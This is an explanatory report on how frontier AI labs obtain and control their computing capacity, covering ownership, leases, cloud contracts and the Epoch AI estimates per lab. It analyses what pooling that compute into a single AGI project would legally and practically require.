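# Who controls frontier AI labs' compute: ownership, cloud contracts and what pooling it would require

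## What does it mean to control a lab's compute?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to build, train and run AI models. Most of it consists of specialized chips, housed by the hundred thousand in data centers. The developers of the most capable models, known as frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and data centers. The other three labs use their parent companies' hardware, which those companies also use for other purposes.

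Who controls this capacity is now a policy question as well as a business one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains that some plans for governing AI would centralize Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for an international version. A single supervised project of either kind would need the rival labs' compute. Pooling means putting that compute at one project's disposal, and how hard it would be depends on what each lab is able to hand over.

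### From the land to the software

The data center campus at Abilene, Texas, is a useful example because much about it is public. It is the first site of Stargate, a building program led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

The bottom layer is land and electricity. Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in a data center directory, lists two high-voltage substations on the campus, a connection to the Texas grid through the utility AEP Texas, and a gas-fired power plant. Oracle (2025) says the gas turbines will eventually serve as backup for the grid supply. The next layer is eight buildings that mainly supply power to the machines and remove their heat. Crusoe (2025), the site's developer, planned them around a closed loop of liquid that cools the chips directly.

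Inside a data center, chips sit in servers, servers sit in racks, and a network connects the racks. Chips that train one model together need the network to exchange results continually. At Abilene, Crusoe (2025) planned for hundreds of thousands of chips on a single network. The same number of chips spread over several campuses may not be able to do the same work.

Software is the top layer. The cloud provider's control software determines which customer can use which machines, so whoever administers it can take a machine away from a customer remotely. The customer's own scheduling software then assigns jobs to the machines it has been given. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, citing the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic spent years on its scheduling software, which spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

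### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Companies usually announce capacity in gigawatts, which can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power covers only the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and Epoch AI estimates that at peak it is about 1.4 times the IT power. This probably explains why Crusoe's announcements list Abilene as a 1.2 GW campus while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 824 MW of IT power. At that ratio, 824 MW of IT power corresponds to 1.15 GW of facility power.

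Electrical power is a poor guide to computing speed unless you know which chips are using it. To compare different chips, Epoch AI takes a chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations per second, divides it by that of Nvidia's H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. The result is in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100e.

The conversion from power to H100e depends on the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allots 1,453 watts of IT power to an H100 and 2,090 watts to a GB200, a newer Nvidia chip worth 2.53 H100e. One gigawatt of IT power can therefore run about 690,000 H100s, or about 480,000 GB200s, which are worth 1.2 million H100e. At the GB200 rate, Abilene's 824 MW comes to roughly 1.0 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.019 million for November 2026. OpenAI's whole fleet, which included older chips, provided about 0.9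 million H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2025.

Although H100-equivalents (H100e) measure the size of computing capacity well, they are a poor guide to how easily it can be transferred. A million H100e of Google chips counts the same as a million H100e of Nvidia chips, but a lab that has written its software for one cannot simply move to the other, a difficulty Anthropic spent years working on.

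### Who holds which right at Abilene

"Control" of a cluster like this covers at least six kinds of right, and no company at Abilene has all of them.

- Ownership changes from layer to layer. Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the land and the electrical equipment, and Crusoe leases the land, according to Baxtel. Crusoe sponsored the buildings jointly with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and with a smaller firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle owns the chips. TechSpot put its planned spending on them at about $40 billion.

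- Physical possession is shared. Oracle took a 15-year lease on the site, as The Decoder reported, so its racks stand in halls that belong to somebody else. Crusoe manages the buildings around them. Its staff could presumably cut the power or the cooling, but that would not give them any right to use the chips.

- Daily operation has several parts. Lancium looks after the site's energy and Crusoe runs the data center, a division of labor that BTW Media describes at another of their Texas sites as well. Oracle runs its cloud software on the machines.

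- The right of use belongs to OpenAI, and it is a right against Oracle. A customer in this position can sue a provider that fails to deliver, but it has no rack of its own to wheel out of the door.

- Lenders have a claim that stays in the background while the borrower pays. JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), and TechSpot put them at $9.6 billion. Construction lenders ordinarily take a lien on the building and its rent, which lets them seize or sell the property after a default. They also tend to want a say before the tenant changes.

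- Governments have authority over everybody on the list. The City of Abilene annexed the land in 2021 and, with Taylor County, granted Lancium tax relief. State regulators handle the permits and building filings. Federal law reaches the companies themselves, wherever their machines stand.

Planning to use a site does not give a company the right to use it. Crusoe is constructing two more buildings on the same campus, which were originally meant to expand OpenAI and Oracle's part of it. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* recounts that Nvidia and Meta reportedly took an interest in the buildings, which eventually went to Microsoft. Microsoft will get the compute because it has the contract.

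### Owning, leasing and buying a service

The largest suppliers, known as hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. They own most of the world's AI compute, though Meta has no cloud business and keeps its machines mainly for its own use. Newer companies that chiefly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. These roles overlap considerably. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and SpaceX rents to Anthropic while running a competing lab. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, so a lab's contract can depend on another contract between its supplier and a third company.

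From these suppliers and from the chipmakers, a lab can get capacity in three ways.

The first way to control compute is to own the chips, or to belong to a company that does. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI (now SpaceXAI) owned most of the compute it used. Google DeepMind has less control than its parent's ownership might suggest, because Google divides its chips between the lab, its other products and outside cloud customers. Google's management can presumably raise or cut DeepMind's share without asking any supplier. Even an owner's control may be limited, since companies sometimes pledge chips as collateral for loans or hold them in joint ventures with investors.

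A lab can also lease identified equipment, meaning particular racks that someone else owns. Anthropic has done this on a very large scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how AI XPV Platform borrows from investors to buy racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. AI XPV Platform is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created to own certain assets and borrow against them. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and the racks are the collateral. If Anthropic defaults, the chip designer Broadcom, which has guaranteed most of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. Separate project companies own the buildings for these racks and rent them to a firm called Fluidstack, which leases them to Anthropic.

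The third way is to buy a cloud service. The provider owns and runs the machines and must supply the customer with an agreed amount of working capacity. The contract may let the provider choose which machines to use. The customer doesn't have to run a data center but depends on the provider. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build their own AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. Partly for that reason, Anthropic is moving toward leasing directly, under a program it calls Anthropic Direct.

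Leases and services both keep the hardware off the lab's own books, and they look alike in a headline about gigawatts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with about $321.4 billion of leases it had signed that had not yet begun. The type of arrangement affects how capacity can be moved to another user. An owner can redirect its chips itself, subject to its lenders and existing customers. A lessee has a claim to specific machines, and a newcomer could in principle take over the lease if the owner of the racks and those who financed them accept the newcomer's credit. A service may not be tied to particular machines, so a transfer depends on whether the provider will serve someone else on the same terms.

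Some of the compute that runs a lab's models is not under the lab's control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI cautions that the developer may be unable to switch those machines to research. As a high estimate, Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Counting every chip that runs a lab's models can therefore overstate how much compute the lab could contribute to a pool.

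### Three degrees of pooling

Priority access is the mildest degree of control. Whoever directs the machines agrees to run the joint project's work ahead of its own, while ownership, contracts and debts stay unchanged. At Abilene, OpenAI could give the project part of its allotment, provided its contract with Oracle lets outsiders use the capacity. Oracle could not simply do the same, since it has already promised the machines to OpenAI. Priority access is also the easiest arrangement to reverse. That suits a lab that is wary of the project, but it makes long training runs harder to plan.

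Under a transfer of contracts, the project replaces the lab as the customer. Contracts often allow this handover of rights, called assignment, only if the other party consents. The supplier has good reason to care who the new customer is, because the project would also have to take on the lab's bills. Many of these agreements contain minimum-spend commitments, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity, and lenders have made loans relying on a particular customer's promise to pay. A supplier might welcome a project backed by a government's credit, but probably not a thinly funded joint venture set up by several labs.

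Transfer of ownership goes furthest, because the project acquires the chips and perhaps the buildings and power equipment too. Labs that rent their fleets would have little to sell, so the project would have to buy from companies like Oracle and the SPVs. Google, Meta and SpaceX could sell chips, but they would be giving up machines that also run their other businesses or serve paying customers. Buying a whole lab would not transfer the hardware it rents. A project that bought OpenAI would acquire its contract for Abilene but none of the racks there, and if that contract has a change-of-control clause, the purchase could allow Oracle to end it.

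## How much of their compute do the frontier labs own?

OpenAI uses chips at Abilene that Oracle owns, and two of the five frontier labs run almost everything on chips that other companies own. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute each lab was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Each central figure is a median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below. Epoch gives a 90% chance that the true value falls within the range shown beside the median.

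| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX (then xAI) |

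The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two renters, use 2.9 million of that, or 48%.

The 48% is rough. Medians do not add exactly when the uncertainty is lopsided, as it is for DeepMind, whose true total could be a million above the median but only about 600,000 below it. The labs with rich parent companies also rent a little compute. Going by the medians in Epoch AI's documentation, Meta's and SpaceX's labs may have rented up to about 150,000 H100e between them, which would bring the rented share to around 50%. The bigger uncertainty is how much compute Google and Meta allot to their labs. With the other three labs at their medians, the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic is 38% if DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are both at the top of their ranges, or 57% if both are at the bottom.

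Either renter could still become an owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions reports that both were interested in owning chips and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes a deal for Anthropic to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's chips, which is more power than all the chips Anthropic used drew at the end of 2025. But an announced purchase can turn into a lease like the one with AI XPV Platform.

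### From gigawatts to chips

Of the five labs, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power. By its account, capacity tripled during 2024, from about 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW, and had roughly tripled again, to 1.9 GW, when 2025 ended. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips in four steps.

1. Adjust the power figure. OpenAI rounded it, so the true number could be 50 MW higher or lower. OpenAI also did not specify IT power or facility power. Epoch's researchers put 90% on IT power, partly because the other reading would leave OpenAI with a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. They also allow for error in OpenAI's own count, leaning slightly upward. The median after these adjustments is 1,950 MW.

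2. Work out which chips used the power. OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia chips and rents them for years at a time, so its additions in any year should resemble what Nvidia was selling shortly before. Suppose Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s, at 1,500 watts each, and older A100s, at 1,000 watts. H100s would account for 60% of the power. A lab that added 100 MW would then have added 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s, which comes to 40,000 of each.

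3. Divide the power for each type of chip by the IT power that one such chip needs. This includes about 14% on top of the server's own draw, for networking and other computing equipment.

4. Convert each type of chip to H100e and add them up. The median is 1.74 million.

The range comes from repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible values. One input is the delay between Nvidia selling a chip and the chip going into use, which could be from six weeks to six months. A longer delay means OpenAI's fleet has fewer of the efficient new chips, and so provides fewer H100e from the same power.

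A second method estimates compute from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The researchers used these totals to estimate its spending rate at the end of 2025, then divided by the going price of chip-hours to get 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods differ by 6%, which is good support for the estimate because they use largely separate evidence. They differ more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Estimating the spending rate on a given date from annual totals takes some guesswork when a company is growing this fast.

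Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence, a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had reasons to make a competitor look small. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, which provides 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with roughly 977 for the rest of the fleet. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, and multiplying it by the median of 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e.

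The physical evidence fits this estimate better than spending does. Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) at the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, its program for Anthropic. A site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic too, and Anthropic rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Late growth and cheaper chips could explain much of that gap, but the gap is still a reason to take the wide range seriously.

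### Counting models that a cloud company serves

It is debatable whether a lab's total should include the machines on which cloud companies host its models. Epoch AI follows the labs' accounts, which treat this hosting differently. Anthropic pays for the computing, books all the revenue and then gives the cloud company a share, so its total of 1.19 million H100e includes these machines, which probably made up about 10% of its compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the machines on which Microsoft served its models and booked only 20% of the sales, a share it stopped receiving after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Its total of 1.74 million H100e therefore probably excludes those machines.

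OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue of $30 billion in early 2026 would have been $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting.

Excluding hosted capacity lowers Anthropic's total to about 1.07 million H100e and the two labs' combined total to 2.8 million. This suits an estimate of what the labs could bring to a pool. Including hosted capacity for both, with the high estimate for Microsoft, raises the combined total to nearly 3.4 million. Their share of the five labs' compute rises only from 47% to 51%, but the difference is more than half a million H100e, close to SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the time.

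### The hyperscalers' share

Most of the companies that rent compute to the labs are hyperscalers. According to Epoch AI's current figure, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI put the share at about two-thirds in a newsletter post that drew on the same data project.

The five companies buy a smaller share of Nvidia's output than that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses Nvidia's statements and analysts' estimates to attribute a little over 55% of Nvidia's recent data center revenue to them, with Microsoft the largest buyer at around 21%. The difference comes from chips they designed themselves, mainly Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The count assigns all of these chips to the company that designed them. That was reasonable for 2025 but is becoming less so, because Broadcom, which supplies the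 TPUs, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100e were running, and the five labs' 6.1 million made up 38% of that. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the labs' share was closer to half. Either way, a great deal of compute was used for other purposes, such as recommending videos, running smaller companies' models, or working on biology and robotics.

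The ownership figures are based on practical control rather than legal title, so Epoch AI may count a cluster as belonging to a technology company even if outside investors own part of it.

### Google

Google has more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of that figure.

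To estimate DeepMind's share of that total, Epoch AI first subtracts chips that Google had acquired but not yet put to work, which leaves about 3.4 million H100e. Google's chief financial officer has said that roughly half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half ran DeepMind's models, because Google Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half to DeepMind, which comes to 46% of the whole, or 1.58 million H100e.

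The two percentages involve a lot of guesswork. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported almost $17 billion in expenses for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly for shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, but Google gets its compute more cheaply because it uses its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. That weakly suggests about 1 million H100e for DeepMind's research alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis has gone further and assigned about 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training. That is hard to reconcile with the even split that Google disclosed, because adding the consumer Gemini products would leave almost nothing for Google's advertising systems.

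Google rents out a great deal of computing capacity. Its customers include Anthropic and Meta, and by mid-2026 Google Cloud had a backlog of $514 billion in signed but undelivered business (Haranas 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). Google also sells TPU systems outright. SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic alone to want at least a million TPUs. Yet Google is itself short of compute and has been leasing it from others, including its competitor SpaceX.

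DeepMind and Google Cloud compete for the same chips. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, said in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research gets compute first and that Google plans for its other businesses afterwards. He described this as "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). In August, however, analysts at SemiAnalysis had concluded that the Gemini and cloud teams had fought over compute and the cloud team had won, as 博阳 (2026) recounts in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*. They reached this view after Google replaced DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in day-to-day management and several senior researchers left.

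Neither account gives figures for DeepMind's allotment. Both could be partly true, since a lab can have priority even when most of the machines are already committed to customers. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to the cloud business in 2026, much as in 2025. The shortage has affected customers. In June, Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded its capacity, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026).

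Pichai could presumably assign DeepMind's allotment to a joint project, but not the capacity Google Cloud has promised to customers. DeepMind could not commit either by itself. Lead time would also be a problem. Pichai said Google's current compute reflects choices he made in 2024, and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027.

### Meta

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, four-fifths of it in Nvidia chips and the rest in AMD chips. Roughly 1.7 million H100e were in operation, many of them running recommender systems rather than frontier models. These systems choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, and support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year.

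Epoch AI assumes Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half of the chips Meta was running, within a range of a third to four-fifths, and calls the estimate "vibe-sy". Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 thought recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributed to the lab about half of the compute Meta added that year. Meta had said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but that category includes ordinary buildings and servers, so the statement is weak evidence of how Meta divided its AI chips. Meta then spent heavily on hiring for the lab. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute", but keeping that promise was up to him rather than the lab's researchers.

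The lab's dependence on rented chips is growing. At the end of 2025 they gave it perhaps 91,000 H100e, against 892,000 from Meta's own fleet. But Meta had by then signed or reportedly agreed deals with four suppliers:

- CoreWeave, $14.2 billion through 2031
- Google, $10 billion over six years
- Oracle, about $20 billion, which neither company had confirmed
- Nebius, another neocloud, $3 billion over five years

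Together they would cost around $7–8 billion a year. At the estimate's price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 600,000 to 700,000 H100e, a large addition for a lab that had about a million. Delivery has been slower than the headlines suggested. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 imply that Meta was paying it at an annual rate of at most $800 million, about a third of what Meta would eventually pay CoreWeave each year.

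Meta had no cloud division at the time, although it was considering selling some capacity from 2026. It therefore had fewer commitments to outsiders for the use of its own chips than Google did. Those chips may be the easiest large fleet in the country for a single management to redirect, though doing so would reduce Meta's advertising revenue. Meta would also have to consult other owners about some future sites, including Hyperion, a large data center it is developing that outside investors will partly own.

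### SpaceX

SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because most of it sits on two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceX has described in its financial filings. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, equivalent to about 276,000 H100s (H100e). The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to slightly more H100s than all of Colossus 1. Smaller sites and rented capacity provided perhaps another 61,000 H100e. At least some of the rented capacity probably came from Oracle, whose chips xAI had used to train an earlier model, Grok 2. Epoch AI's documentation gives a total of 635,000 H100e, slightly above the 615,000 in its launch announcement.

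Since then SpaceX has grown its fleet and rented out much of it. By mid-2026 it had about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, which left SpaceXAI with at most about 1.1 million H100e. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, is paying $150 million a month. The three deals would bring in about $28 billion a year.

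The Google price works out at more than $11 per chip-hour, if the chips run around the clock and the fee covers nothing else. That is more than three times the $3.30 per GB200-hour reported in August 2025 surveys. An owner that can charge this much gives up a lot of income by keeping chips for its own lab or lending them to a joint project.

Even so, SpaceXAI may not end up with less compute. On the same forecast, Colossus 2 alone should reach around 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. SpaceXAI will share the compute that isn't rented out with the team from Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX bought in 2026. The rental deals show that SpaceX decides who uses the compute. It rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own lab, and would now need Anthropic's cooperation to put that site into a pool.

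### How large could a pool be?

A single American project that combined all the compute the five labs used would have had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. It would have had much more if it also took over the rest of the hyperscalers' fleets, since their 71% of all chips sold comes to about 14 million H100e, including some chips not yet installed and some outside the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, or about 1 million H100e, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

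Much of the labs' compute is needed to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, while Anthropic's spending went mostly to research and training. With DeepMind's roughly 1 million H100e for research included, the three labs would have had about 2.5 million H100e to give a project while still serving their users. Epoch AI calculates that 1 million H100e is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The 2.5 million figure doesn't account for differences between the labs' chips or the distances between their campuses.

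The end-2025 figures are already well out of date. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Companies that own their compute are expanding too. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the same quarter, more than half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025, though some may be for other buyers.

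In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of the year, and expected their computing power to grow about fourfold. The two labs would then have nearly 12 million H100e, almost twice what all five labs used a year earlier, and others would own nearly all of it. World capacity was growing only about threefold a year. If two labs with a fifth of the total kept growing that much faster, they would have around 80% within five years, though they would probably reach the limits of chip production first.

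## What do OpenAI's compute contracts give it?

OpenAI owns so little hardware that it could contribute almost nothing to a joint project except its contract rights. For years Microsoft was its main compute supplier and could stop it from buying elsewhere. OpenAI has since made agreements with at least nine other companies. Some are firm purchases of computing, and others are options, plans to buy chips, or a lease on a campus still under construction.

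### How Microsoft's exclusivity ended

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. According to PPC Land, OpenAI ran its computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gained exclusive commercial access to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. In 2025 the companies dropped the restriction on where OpenAI could buy computing, and in 2026 they dropped the one on where it could sell its models.

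In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over OpenAI's new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new business before going to a competitor (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training, which suggests that OpenAI still needed its permission. GeekWire noted that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle on Stargate. OpenAI made a large new Azure commitment at the same time.

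Microsoft's right of first refusal lasted nine months. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up the right. Microsoft seems to have traded its say over OpenAI's suppliers for that order.

Microsoft kept its API exclusivity under that agreement. It told investors that the exclusivity would last "until AGI or through 2030", although OpenAI could now serve US national security customers from any cloud. OpenAI could train a model on Amazon's machines but could not offer most business customers API access to it there, so other companies' clouds were less useful to OpenAI than their size suggested.

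The April 2026 renegotiation also removed this limit. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Azure remains its primary cloud, and new products appear there first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, with the total now capped.

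The announced terms no longer give Microsoft a veto over where OpenAI gets its compute. Microsoft still has considerable influence, now mostly commercial, and OpenAI's many signed contracts have not yet made it independent of Microsoft, its first supplier. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports a stake of about 25% in OpenAI and $24.1 billion of revenue from it in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft, about half of OpenAI's total costs.

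### The main agreements

OpenAI's agreements overlap, so adding up the gigawatts would count some capacity twice. TensorWave's data centers, for example, will use part of the 6 GW of chips in OpenAI's deal with AMD.

| Company | Amount | Term | Capacity | What OpenAI gets | Known exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion on top of earlier commitments | Estimated at six years | Not reported | Cloud service | Not reported |
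| Oracle | $300 billion | Five years from 2027 | About 5 GW | Cloud service | Not reported |
| Amazon | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | Eight years for the extension | 2 GW of Trainium chips | Cloud service | Not reported |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Through 2029 | Not reported | Cloud service | Not reported |
| Cerebras | About $20 billion | Options run through 2030 | Probably 0.75 GW, with options on 1.25 GW | Computing on Cerebras chips | OpenAI can leave the options unused |
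| TensorWave | Not disclosed | Six years | 457 MW | Cloud service with no other tenants | Not reported |
| SB Energy | Not disclosed | 20 years | 10 GW planned, first 800 MW in 2028 | Lease of a campus | Nvidia reportedly covers losses if OpenAI leaves |
| Nvidia | Up to $100 billion, to be invested in OpenAI | Deployment from late 2026 | At least 10 GW | Chip supply | Began as a letter of intent |
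| AMD | Not reported | Not reported | 6 GW | Chip supply, and warrants for AMD shares | Not reported |
| Broadcom | Estimated at $350 billion | Estimated at seven years | 10 GW | Custom chips | Not reported |

OpenAI's largest purchase of computing is its contract with Oracle. According to Briefly's *OpenAI reportedly on the hook for $300B Oracle Cloud bill*, the contract averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Oracle has borrowed heavily to deliver it. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded and pre-empts media reports* (Dina, 2026) quotes Oracle's November 2026 statement that it had all the money it needed. Oracle also said that Abilene was nearly complete and that the first racks for its next campus, Shackelford, would arrive within weeks. Most of the 5 GW had not yet been delivered.

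Amazon's first contract, for $38 billion, gave OpenAI immediate use of Amazon's cloud. An OpenAI memo, as summarized by AllMind, describes the contract's $100 billion extension and the 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips. In a tally of OpenAI's deals, the venture investor Tunguz lists $22.4 billion from CoreWeave, in three successive orders of $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion. Google also supplies OpenAI, according to Peers in *AWS Joins OpenAI Club*, but the size of that arrangement is not public.

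TensorWave, a neocloud that runs only AMD hardware, will supply OpenAI with 457 MW of capacity. The first machines should be running in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). At Tunguz's benchmark of $35 billion a gigawatt, 457 MW would cost about $16 billion. TensorWave's last funding round raised $350 million, so delivery depends on much more financing.

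OpenAI probably got most of the compute it was using in March 2026 through service contracts rather than leases. Under US accounting rules, a contract counts as a lease if the customer controls the use of identified equipment, and the customer generally records a liability once the lease begins. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* puts OpenAI's lease liabilities that month at less than $750 million, a small fraction of the tens of billions of dollars it spends on compute each year. A joint project that took over the service contracts would have no claim to particular racks.

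### Options and chip deals

OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips and sells computing on them, is partly an option. Claw Times, citing CNBC's account of the chipmaker's share filing, reports that OpenAI can buy an additional 1.25 GW through 2030. Cerebras also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, on up to 33.4 million of its shares. The warrants vest in full only if OpenAI buys 2 GW, which implies that the firm order is about 0.75 GW. OpenAI can decline the rest, but some of its warrants would then not vest.

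Delivery will be slow. Cerebras had $24.6 billion of signed but undelivered business at the end of 2025, presumably most of it from OpenAI, and expected to book only 15% of that as revenue in 2026 and 2027.

The Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals are for chips, which are unusable without a building and a power supply. Nvidia's was the loosest of the three, as it began in September 2025 as a letter of intent, a statement of plans that usually binds neither side to the main deal. According to Token Wisdom, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came online, and OpenAI would spend the money on Nvidia systems. In the funding round that OpenAI announced in February 2026, Nvidia's share was $30 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*, and Amazon's was $50 billion.

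Sullivan & Cromwell, OpenAI's law firm on the AMD deal, describes it as a partnership to deploy 6 GW of AMD's chips. AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. The Broadcom deal covers custom chips. Tunguz estimates its value at $350 billion by multiplying 10 GW by a benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI could meet these targets without owning the chips, as the TensorWave deal shows. The chip deals are best understood as a place in the manufacturers' plans. That place would have some value to a joint project during a shortage, but it would not give the project a working cluster.

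### Stargate and the Ohio campus

SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion project. That figure was an ambition, and no single contract covers it. At the Abilene site, OpenAI's contract is with Oracle, which is a tenant there, so OpenAI has no direct claim on the landlord. A joint project that wanted Stargate's compute would have to work through a similar chain of agreements at each site.

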